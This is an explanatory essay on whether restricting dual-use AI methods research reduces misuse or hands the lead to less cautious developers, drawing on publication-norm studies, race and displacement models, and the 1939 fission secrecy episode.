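# Does restricting dual-use AI research reduce misuse, or hand the field to less cautious developers?

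## What restricting AI methods research means, and the two opposing claims

Dual-use research produces results that people can use for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Familiar examples are nuclear physics, microbiology and cryptography. Scientists and governments have long limited parts of these fields through norms, such as review before publication, and laws, such as export controls. The dispute over artificial intelligence is newer and centres on methods research, which is work on general techniques for building, training or running AI systems rather than on one application. Some people want developers to slow this work, withhold it, or submit it to review before it spreads. Others reply that such restrictions barely hinder misusers and give the lead to less careful developers.

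A research restriction is any limit on doing, funding, publishing or sharing research, whether voluntary or required by law. It differs from a deployment decision, which is a developer's choice of who may use a finished model, for what, and under which safeguards. A company can make the two choices separately, for example by publishing a method but refusing to sell the model it built with it.

### Why a general method has no harmful part to remove

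*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". Both benign and harmful tasks can require intelligence, so a technique that makes machines better at tasks in general helps with both.

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the developers of the open language model Tülu 3 named and described in *Tulu 3* (2024). A language model writes an answer to a prompt. A small program, the verifier, checks the answer. If the answer is correct the model receives a fixed reward, and otherwise it receives nothing; the training algorithm then shifts the model's parameters so that rewarded answers become more likely. Written out, training maximises the average, over the model's own answers, of

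v(x, y) − β · KL[π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, v the verifier's score (10 for a correct answer in Tülu 3's case, 0 otherwise), π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily training penalises the drift.

The formula contains no subject matter. That comes from the prompts and the verifier, which whoever runs the training supplies separately. The Tülu developers supplied about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions for which a program can check the response. This training raised their smaller model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 84.3% to 87.6%. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) explains that, for programming, the verifier can run the code and check whether it passes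 its tests. A verifier that checked whether the code broke into a computer would work with the same algorithm, so the Tülu paper contains no dangerous passage that an editor could remove.

Limiting the method would also affect much ordinary work. After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way, other groups adopted the approach for mathematics and code, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the methods developers often use to finetune language models.

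A model can even develop a harmful ability without being trained on a harmful task. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks and that the skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously.

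Research on dangerous pathogens is different, because a rule can name the results to be prevented. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven, including making a biological agent more transmissible, helping it defeat a vaccine, altering the range of hosts it infects, and reconstituting an extinct agent. Reviewers can check a proposed experiment against that list. But *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. Even in biology, the policy restricts work on organisms rather than general methods. It mostly does not cover purely computational work, including software that designs novel agents, until a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

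AI research differs in how close it is to a specific abuse. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that clones a particular person's voice, which a fraudster could use almost unchanged. They allowed that such cases may warrant special caution.

### Method, application, weights and service

People who argue about "dangerous AI research" often fail to distinguish four things. The general method is the technique itself, which spreads as text. Anyone with enough skill, data and computing power can rebuild it. A harmful application is one use of the method, such as software that writes personalised phishing messages. Trained weights are the numbers that training produces, which encode the model's abilities. If a developer releases them as open weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A deployed service is a model that stays on the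 developer's computers and answers requests from outside.

Developers can adjust restrictions after release only when they offer a model as a service. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic set its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, to a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, and accepted that they would block some harmless uses. It also adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms than those on the earlier Fable 5 had at launch. None of this affected how anyone trains a model. Developers can also build and use a model without deploying it widely. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its own staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, while only certain customers outside the company had access. Deployment can still help rivals build models to a small extent, since a rival with access to a service can train its own model on the answers to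 gain similar abilities, a practice called distillation.

A limit on one of the four may leave the others unrestricted. In 2019, for instance, OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 text generator. This was a limit on weights, so its effects are weak evidence about what would happen if a laboratory kept a training method to itself.

### The forms a restriction can take

Researchers can publish some parts of their work and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list these parts as basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Brundage and colleagues explain that the less a paper contains, the more skill and computing power another group needs to reproduce the capability, which hinders legitimate users as well as criminals. The main forms of restriction are listed below, from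 mildest to strictest.

| Form | What happens | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The authors publish later, or use staged release: more people or stronger versions at each step | The authors and their employer |
| Omission of details | The paper appears without the code, data or settings that others need to reproduce it | The authors; readers must rebuild what is missing |
| Sharing with vetted readers | Only people who meet set conditions, such as good information security, see the result | The authors, and readers who accept the conditions |
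| Prepublication review | Someone assesses the paper for possible harm before it becomes public | People who work or publish under the laboratory, journal or conference that runs the review |
| Funding halt | A funder stops paying for a kind of work | Those who take that funder's money |
| Classification | A state makes the result secret by law | People whom that state's secrecy law reaches, chiefly its employees and contractors |
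| Ban on the work | The law forbids the research itself | Everyone in the jurisdiction, and usually no one outside it |

The order is rough. A review board that rejects most papers bites harder than a ban that no one enforces.

The right-hand column matters more to the dispute than the left. The American pathogen policy is a funding halt under which a researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science money for up to five years. But it covers only researchers who receive or apply for federal funds, institutions that receive them, and the agencies that pay. It encourages everyone else to follow, and the U.S. Government concedes in a footnote that stopping the work across all American organisations will take new legislation. Of the forms in the table, only a ban that every capable country enforces would prevent independent discovery, in which people without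 access to the first finding reach the same result themselves.

### The claim that limits deny or delay dangerous capability

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, give a strong version of the case for limits. They begin with the unilateralist's curse: when any one of several parties can take an action, it tends to happen too often because the most optimistic party decides. If nine in ten groups building powerful AI are careful, the tenth may still be the most likely to scale up and deploy, and open publication gives it what the other nine have learned. Withholding research widens the leaders' advantage and gives them extra time they can spend on safety. With fewer groups near the front, each should also feel less pressure to cut corners. Finally, a laboratory can release a withheld result later but can't take back a published one, so under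 deep uncertainty, wrongly withholding does less harm than wrongly publishing.

Others had defended narrower versions. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, wanted machine learning to adopt publication norms like those in computer security, synthetic biology and nuclear physics. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) that researchers should suppress findings in rare cases. Scharre's test was whether a harmful finding is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Clark accepted that this would slow research but thought it was worth it.

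Wasil and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks too: outside safety researchers lose the access they need to find flaws, and benefits arrive later. They also say that their argument about races depends on the leading developers being fairly responsible. Another of their premises was that scientists in authoritarian states would struggle to find the key insights alone, because much of the top talent worked in the United States and Britain. That premise is hard to rely on now that DeepSeek has helped spread reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

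### The claim that limits remove the careful and leave the careless

The opposing case also assumes that some developers are more cautious than others. A general method has no separate harmful part to forbid, so a limit must cover the whole method, and competent groups elsewhere will find it anyway. A voluntary limit mostly restrains people who already worry about harm, and a legal one applies only within its jurisdiction. After some months, the capability still exists, but the leading developers are those who ignored the limit or were never subject to it. Defenders also start late because they couldn't study the method in the open.

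Around 2019, the best-documented holders of this view defended the part of it that says restriction is futile. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could do the same; Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed one of them, Aaron Gokaslan. Rowan Zellers and his team at the University of Washington built Grover, a fake news generator, because they reasoned that attackers would easily make their own and that defenders needed one to practise on. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous, and later that their dangers were a reason for more openness. Zellers and Socher were making a claim about the offense-defense balance of knowledge, meaning whether publishing a result helps those who would misuse it more than those who would protect against misuse. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study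 of dual use in language technology, reports a related argument, that machine learning is too general to halt and that regulators should forbid the misuse instead.

As Shevlane and Dafoe record it, none of that was about who leads. The worry about leadership is clearest where states compete. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly, so that each can take time over safety without fearing that the other will race ahead. Each side would see all of the other's AI research, and the two would then agree on what to ban. The proposal treats displacement as a real danger that a treaty could remove, which puts its designers in neither camp.

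Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should disregard the fact that another group will soon publish the same thing, and should ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This is a sound way for a field to choose a norm, but it is less helpful to a laboratory whose competitors have no intention of adopting that norm, which is the situation the displacement argument describes.

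### How the question arose, and why secrecy is not evidence of caution

The 2018 malicious-use report did much to put publication norms on the AI field's agenda. It followed a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for security reasons, and suggested exploring several models without endorsing any: risk assessment before publication, sharing among trusted organisations, and central access, where customers use a capability remotely and never receive the code. They noted that other groups reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, and they doubted that limits on code alone could fully succeed, but they expected a mix of measures to reduce the risk from less capable attackers. A year later,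 after the GPT-2 decision, *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) described the community as divided.

Brundage and colleagues also warned against using misuse as an excuse for secrecy that really serves corporate competitiveness. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" generative-AI papers, to keep competitors from benefiting. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reposted a passage in which a DeepMind researcher said "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the network design behind most current language models. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the chief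 executive of the startup Iris.ai objected that the rules would stifle innovation. This objection is about the pace of progress rather than the risk of careless rivals.

Anthropic had given a different reason for a similar practice. Wasil and colleagues cite its 2023 statement that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Outsiders who know only that a paper was not published cannot tell which motive was behind the decision. Trade secrecy now affects safety findings too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

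Withholding research may also lead researchers to move to other developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that, according to the firm Zeki Data, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's analysts think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. Current and former staff also cited rivals' pay, pre-IPO stock and low morale, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rules. They also don't show that the researchers went to less careful developers.

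### What a test has to measure

The answer depends on how a restriction affects the amount of misuse and who leads the field. Both need a comparison with what would have happened without the restriction, because a before-and-after count can mislead. Misuse can rise after a restriction because computing became cheaper, and a laboratory can lose its lead for reasons unrelated to its publication policy.

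A restriction's effect on misuse depends first on how long it delays others from obtaining a result that would otherwise have spread freely. Suppose a laboratory would have published a method in January but withholds it for a year, and a rival publishes the same method in May. The restriction delayed the method's spread by only four months. If the laboratory would have kept the method secret anyway for commercial reasons, the restriction added no delay. How much a delay matters depends on uplift, which is how much the knowledge raises a person's ability to cause harm, and on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible.

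Displacement measures a restriction's effect on who leads the field. It is the share of restricted work that other developers take up because of the restriction. If a rule stops ten projects and rivals then carry out six of them, two of which they had already planned, displacement is four in ten. Displacement counts against the rule only if the rivals are less careful, which requires separate evidence, such as the safeguards they put on the models they deploy.

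## What models of publication, races and displacement predict

A model can show how much displacement would stop a restriction from helping, and how much time the restriction must gain to be useful, but it can't predict either amount. Some researchers have modelled how a publication changes what attackers and defenders can do. Others have modelled how developers behave when a rival is close behind. The two kinds of model sometimes favour opposite policies.

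### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe compare what a publication adds to attackers' abilities with what it adds to defenders'. They count only effects on security, not benefits such as economic growth. A researcher could therefore agree that a paper helps attackers more than defenders and still have good reason to publish it.

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Publication does little harm if attackers would have discovered the result themselves or learned it from one another. They warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A state's disinformation agency may employ people who could do the research themselves, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power.

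To use a paper, attackers must also notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may take almost nothing or a large investment. Publication therefore gives the most help to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what researchers release. An original insight helps expert groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled groups, because experts could write it from the paper, and trained weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. Defensive work can help attackers too, since they can learn from a detector's design what to evade.

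Publishing a warning does little for defenders if there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, because they already know about it. Even if they learn something new, someone has to work on a solution, a solution has to exist, and it has to reach the people at risk. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and owners would have had to change their locks by hand, building by building. There is hardly any defence against the misuse of some knowledge, such as the design of a uranium centrifuge, which does not help anyone build a stronger bunker.

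### Why norms from software security transfer poorly

In the 2019 debate over GPT-2, both sides borrowed standards from software security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan, who had rebuilt the model, objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, while security researchers often wait only about one month.

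Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. Flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may already know about a given flaw. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

Much AI misuse exploits social habits. Criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice. That habit is useful, and nobody can patch it as they would software. Some researchers proposed warning the public about machine-written text, but constant suspicion is a burden and could make people distrust true information.

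Detection software offers limited protection. The developers of Grover, a fake news generator, found that articles that had slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many such articles. Detecting cloned voices might require monitoring calls, using a lot of computing power and tolerating false alarms. The likely defenders are often large platform companies whose own researchers are among the most likely to discover a result independently, so publication adds little to what they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more security harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software security.

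Their contrast is weaker now that models such as Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws, which programmers can patch. But publishing a way to train such a model would still differ from disclosing a flaw, because no single patch would be enough. Defenders would have to find and repair flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

General methods are harder to judge. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess a paper by the family of models that will follow from it, because early weaknesses disappear. Critics thought GPT-2 was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but researchers soon built generators that took a headline as input. For a method like reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, that family could cover much of what language models do, harmful or not. The framework gives reviewers good questions to ask about such a method, but I would not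 expect two reviewers to agree on the answers.

### Three illustrative calculations

The inputs in these calculations are invented, and the results are illustrations rather than estimates.

**Displacement.** Suppose a limit stops a careful developer's project, and give the risk from that project the value 1. Because of the limit, other developers take up a share d of the work, and each unit of it is k times as risky in their hands. The risk after the limit is d × k, so the limit lowers risk only when

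d × k < 1

If rivals take up 40% of the restricted work (d = 0.4) and are twice as risky (k = 2), the limit lowers risk by 20%. If they are three times as risky, it raises risk by 20%. The break-even value of k is 1/d, which is 2.5 in this case. If rivals take up a tenth of the work, they would have to be more than ten times as risky for the limit to raise risk. If they take up all of it, the limit raises risk even when they are only slightly less careful. Researchers can estimate d from what happened to work after past restrictions, but k is much harder to observe. The calculation also assumes that risk is proportional to the amount of work, which understates the danger if the small share that moves determines who leads.

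**Time bought.** Suppose n groups could each find a withheld result, each has the same chance q of finding it in any year, and their chances are independent. All of them fail in a given year with probability (1 − q)^n. The expected wait until one succeeds, in years, is therefore

1 / (1 − (1 − q)^n)

With q = 0.1, one group working alone would need ten years on average, two groups about 5.3 years and ten groups about 1.5. The formula uses whole years, so the wait can never fall below one. It also treats q as constant, although news that a method works may encourage others to look for it. If an announcement raised q to 0.3, the expected wait for two groups would fall from 5.3 years to about two, even if the announcement contained no details. The best available guide to q is how soon others matched AI methods that laboratories withheld.

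A result can be likely to get out even when each laboratory that holds it is unlikely to publish it, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If five laboratories hold the same result and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how a group can take a harmful action even when everyone means well. Each group estimates the value of acting, with some unbiased random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, so nobody should act. A single group would still act about 16% of the time, and with four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about half. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits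 to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859 because he thought a few would do little harm.

A group that knows it is in this position can demand stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, where the values of possible actions also vary with a standard deviation of 1, each of two groups should act only if its estimate of an action's value exceeds 0.54, and each of four groups only if its estimate exceeds 1. Groups can also share their reasoning, vote, or defer to a law. National law solves only part of the problem, because the most optimistic country can still go ahead.

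Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own advice: much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his peers. They answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that in earlier centuries excessive deference to authority may have offset the curse. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that the effect is mostly beneficial. The objection has some force for AI methods, since a rule that restrains rash laboratories will sometimes block a laboratory that is right to publish.

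### The race model: a lead pays for safety

The curse arises among groups that want the same thing, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that want to beat each other. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

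If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs two effects of cutting safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the probability of disaster from the model's formulas when μ = 2.

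| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The danger is also higher when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising.

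When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. A leader that is 1 ahead can choose complete safety.

A leader widens Δ by keeping a method to itself, but if it stops working on the method, Δ narrows and it may lose first place. The race model therefore supports withholding by the leader and counts against a halt that binds only the leader. The claim that limits hand the field to careless developers is much stronger against limits on research than against limits on publication.

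But the model can't show that the new leader would be careless. Its teams all have the same values and differ in safety only because they differ in capability. They also can't watch each other over time and respond.

### How openness narrows a lead

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, makes the same point about leads, but in words. If everyone has the same algorithms and source code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay close to the leader. Suppose that making a system safe takes six extra months, and that this work can start only once the rest of the system is finished. A leader that is two years ahead can do the work and stay ahead. A leader that is one month ahead would lose first place by doing it, possibly to a less careful team. A safety measure that makes a system run a hundred times more slowly creates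 the same problem. The more capable teams there are, the more likely it is that one of them would go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom also gives reasons for openness. Outside experts can examine a system without its builders' optimism. If developers expect to share the benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to put speed before safety. His worry about leads concerns the final stages of development. A method published long before then might have spread by that time anyway, so a project could publish early and become secretive later. But a developer that can become secretive at any time can't credibly promise to share.

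Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches the opposite result about openness. In this model, N laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster research improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. A laboratory will accept one more month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

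N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers for three laboratories, this hurdle is 8.3% a month. If the laboratories instead chose one common pace to maximise their joint value, it would be r, or 0.25%.

If every laboratory publishes every finding immediately, none can get ahead, so the term for the prize disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so each takes the whole hazard into account. The hurdle falls to r, and the race slows to the common pace.

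Bostrom and Gan disagree because they make different assumptions about private research. Bostrom assumes that laboratories share most of their knowledge but can still win with a last insight of their own. In Gan's ideal case, there are no private insights. Gan acknowledges that in practice laboratories release work late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read what they publish. Google DeepMind delays some papers for competitive reasons, so the conditions for Gan's result do not hold, and Bostrom's account describes the present industry better.

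### What rivals do when one developer slows down

A race model can predict that rivals will slow down when one developer holds back, rather than take over its work. In Gan's three-laboratory scenario, each laboratory begins by spending half its computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. When one laboratory almost stops this research, the other two cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would lower it to 6%. Restraint by one laboratory therefore reduces the risk, but by only 27% as much as the common rule would.

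A smaller step back can have a different effect. Rivals slow down in response only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value that each surviving laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of laboratories. The threshold is 3 times that value for three laboratories and 15 times for five. If the prize is smaller, rivals speed up. However, Gan treats all laboratories as equally careful, so k in the displacement calculation is always 1. The catastrophe probabilities come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as illustrative.

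Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm moves beyond what is known to be safe, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. When the risk is high, the only such equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader moves a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can occur, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A firm may therefore still pause when it has a close rival, which Bostrom feared might be impossible. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a similar situation, in which firms facing a high risk would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals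 stop.

In the older race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when they know nothing. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because teams in the older model choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward a rival's restraint by holding back themselves. A developer could act on both results to some extent by withholding its methods and disclosing how capable its systems are.

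*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave the same way, a restriction that pushes a careful developer into second place could make it less careful. But withholding methods also leaves followers further behind, which might make them less careful too. The experiment was an idealised game, so the size of the effect in industry is unknown.

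### The case for a cautious leader, and the reply

If leads matter this much, it seems worth having a cautious developer in front. Some safety work may be possible only on a nearly finished system, as in Bostrom's six-month example, and whoever builds the strongest system can do that work first. A leader with a margin can also pause, and may be able to influence the rules for other developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his company supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and he now wants frontier models to face technical testing like the testing aviation regulators require for aircraft. This is a company's account of its own influence, and it doesn't show that the laws would have failed without a frontier developer's support.

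Critics reply that another strong competitor speeds up the race. In Gan's scenario, two laboratories spend 11% of their computing power on capability research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three laboratories the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%. The model assumes the newcomer is no more careful than the others, so it doesn't show the effect of adding a laboratory that is. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that otherwise responsible developers could cut corners if they fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* reported that Amodei himself thinks democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

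The displacement calculation also works in reverse. Suppose a cautious laboratory enters the field and does one unit of work with a risk of 1. In response, rivals drop a fraction d of a unit of their own work, which would have been k times as risky per unit. Total risk falls only if d × k > 1, and restricting the laboratory would backfire under the same condition. So anyone who says that restricting it would backfire must believe that its presence prevents much riskier work by others. Critics who say that the laboratory merely adds to the race must believe that d is small, in which case restricting it would reduce risk. The two conditions may differ somewhat, because rivals may have learned methods from the laboratory that they would keep if it left.

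Much of the argument also depends on whether the leader ever uses its lead to slow down for safety. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such a voluntary pledge would not hold in Gan's model, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again, but it can hold in Fudenberg and Koh's if the firms see the risk as high enough. A leader that never pauses still offers its safety research and its influence on rules, but it gives up the main benefit of a lead in the race models.

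### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Researchers often defend publishing a result by saying that another group would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument from the decision, but it is still worth testing because a laboratory may be right about what its rivals will do.

Withholding a result is pointless only if another group finds it, publishes or misuses it, does so whatever the first laboratory decides, and does so before anyone can make use of the delay.

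In the calculation for the curse, a norm can lower the chance of publication only if no laboratory is certain to publish. If a norm reduced each of the five laboratories' chances from 20% to 5%, the chance that any of them published would fall from 67% to 23%. If four laboratories adopted the norm and one did not, the chance would still fall to 35%. But if that fifth laboratory were certain to publish, the other four could only affect the date of publication.

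The argument then depends on whether "soon" leaves defenders too little time to use the delay, which varies with what they need to do. One month is often enough to patch a software flaw, but it would be useless to a developer that needed six months to make a system safe. With ten groups that each have a 10% chance a year, the average wait of 1.5 years would be long enough for both. A laboratory that relies on this argument should therefore be able to say how long it expects the delay to be.

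Even when all of this holds, the argument shows only that withholding is futile. The claim that withholding does harm also requires that the laboratory lose ground by withholding and that a less careful rival gain from it. A laboratory that keeps a result private but continues to use it does not obviously lose ground.

### Restricting by type of work

Most of these models treat AI research as one quantity that developers can speed up or slow down. Differential technology development is the proposal to slow dangerous kinds of work and speed up those that improve safety. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, but the practice is much older. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, mentions the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking other states impractical.

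The order in which technologies arrive matters because one can reduce the danger of another. *Differential technological development*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, quotes Bostrom's view that getting nanotechnology before superintelligence would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, give the example of low-emission technologies, which reduce the harm from older ways of producing energy. They distinguish safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes for risky technologies. Their approach requires being able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and they think both are sometimes possible.

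In AI, this would mean publishing some work freely while restricting other work. Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, provided that it does not reveal too much else. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and release those first. Such a policy could also reduce the harm from displacement, because k falls if rivals can easily adopt a published safety technique. In the earlier calculation, with d = 0.4, reducing k from 3 to 2 would mean that the limit lowers risk by 20% instead of raising it by 20%.

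General methods are the difficult case. A reviewer can sort applications, datasets and tools by type much more easily than training algorithms.

Developers may also offset part of any gain in safety by moving faster. In Gan's three-laboratory scenario, making safety research more productive leads the laboratories to race harder, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

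## The historical record in nuclear physics and biology

Nuclear physicists and biologists have restricted some of their own research since the 1930s. Their experience gives rough evidence on two questions the models don't settle: how much time restrictions gain, and how much research they shift to others. It is harder to establish whether restraint delayed misuse, because attempts are rare and the people who make them hide their work.

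### Fission research in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England, argued for secrecy before anyone had discovered nuclear fission. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart writes that they also found scientific secrecy "entirely alien".

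News of fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, reached New York in January 1939. Physicists did not yet know whether each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, which would make possible a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Leo Szilard recalled writing to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February. He suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the question privately and publish nothing if neutrons did appear. He said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, but weeks passed without one. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie two days after Szilard and did not mention secrecy. The French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

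Szilard, Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay printing. Fermi had rejected Szilard's first appeal for secrecy but agreed to accept a majority decision. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists submit papers as usual, to establish the date of each discovery, but that journals hold them back. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Niels Bohr agreed to take part, although he doubted that important results would stay secret. A competing group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers, and two prominent British physicists offered their support.

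Joliot-Curie refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and his team feared that if others published first, it would struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power. The French strongly doubted that every laboratory would keep a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees. Even if all of them did, copies circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of 1945, attributes the refusal to a single letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* because it had been submitted before all the Americans joined. In both accounts, an apparent American breach helped to end the agreement.

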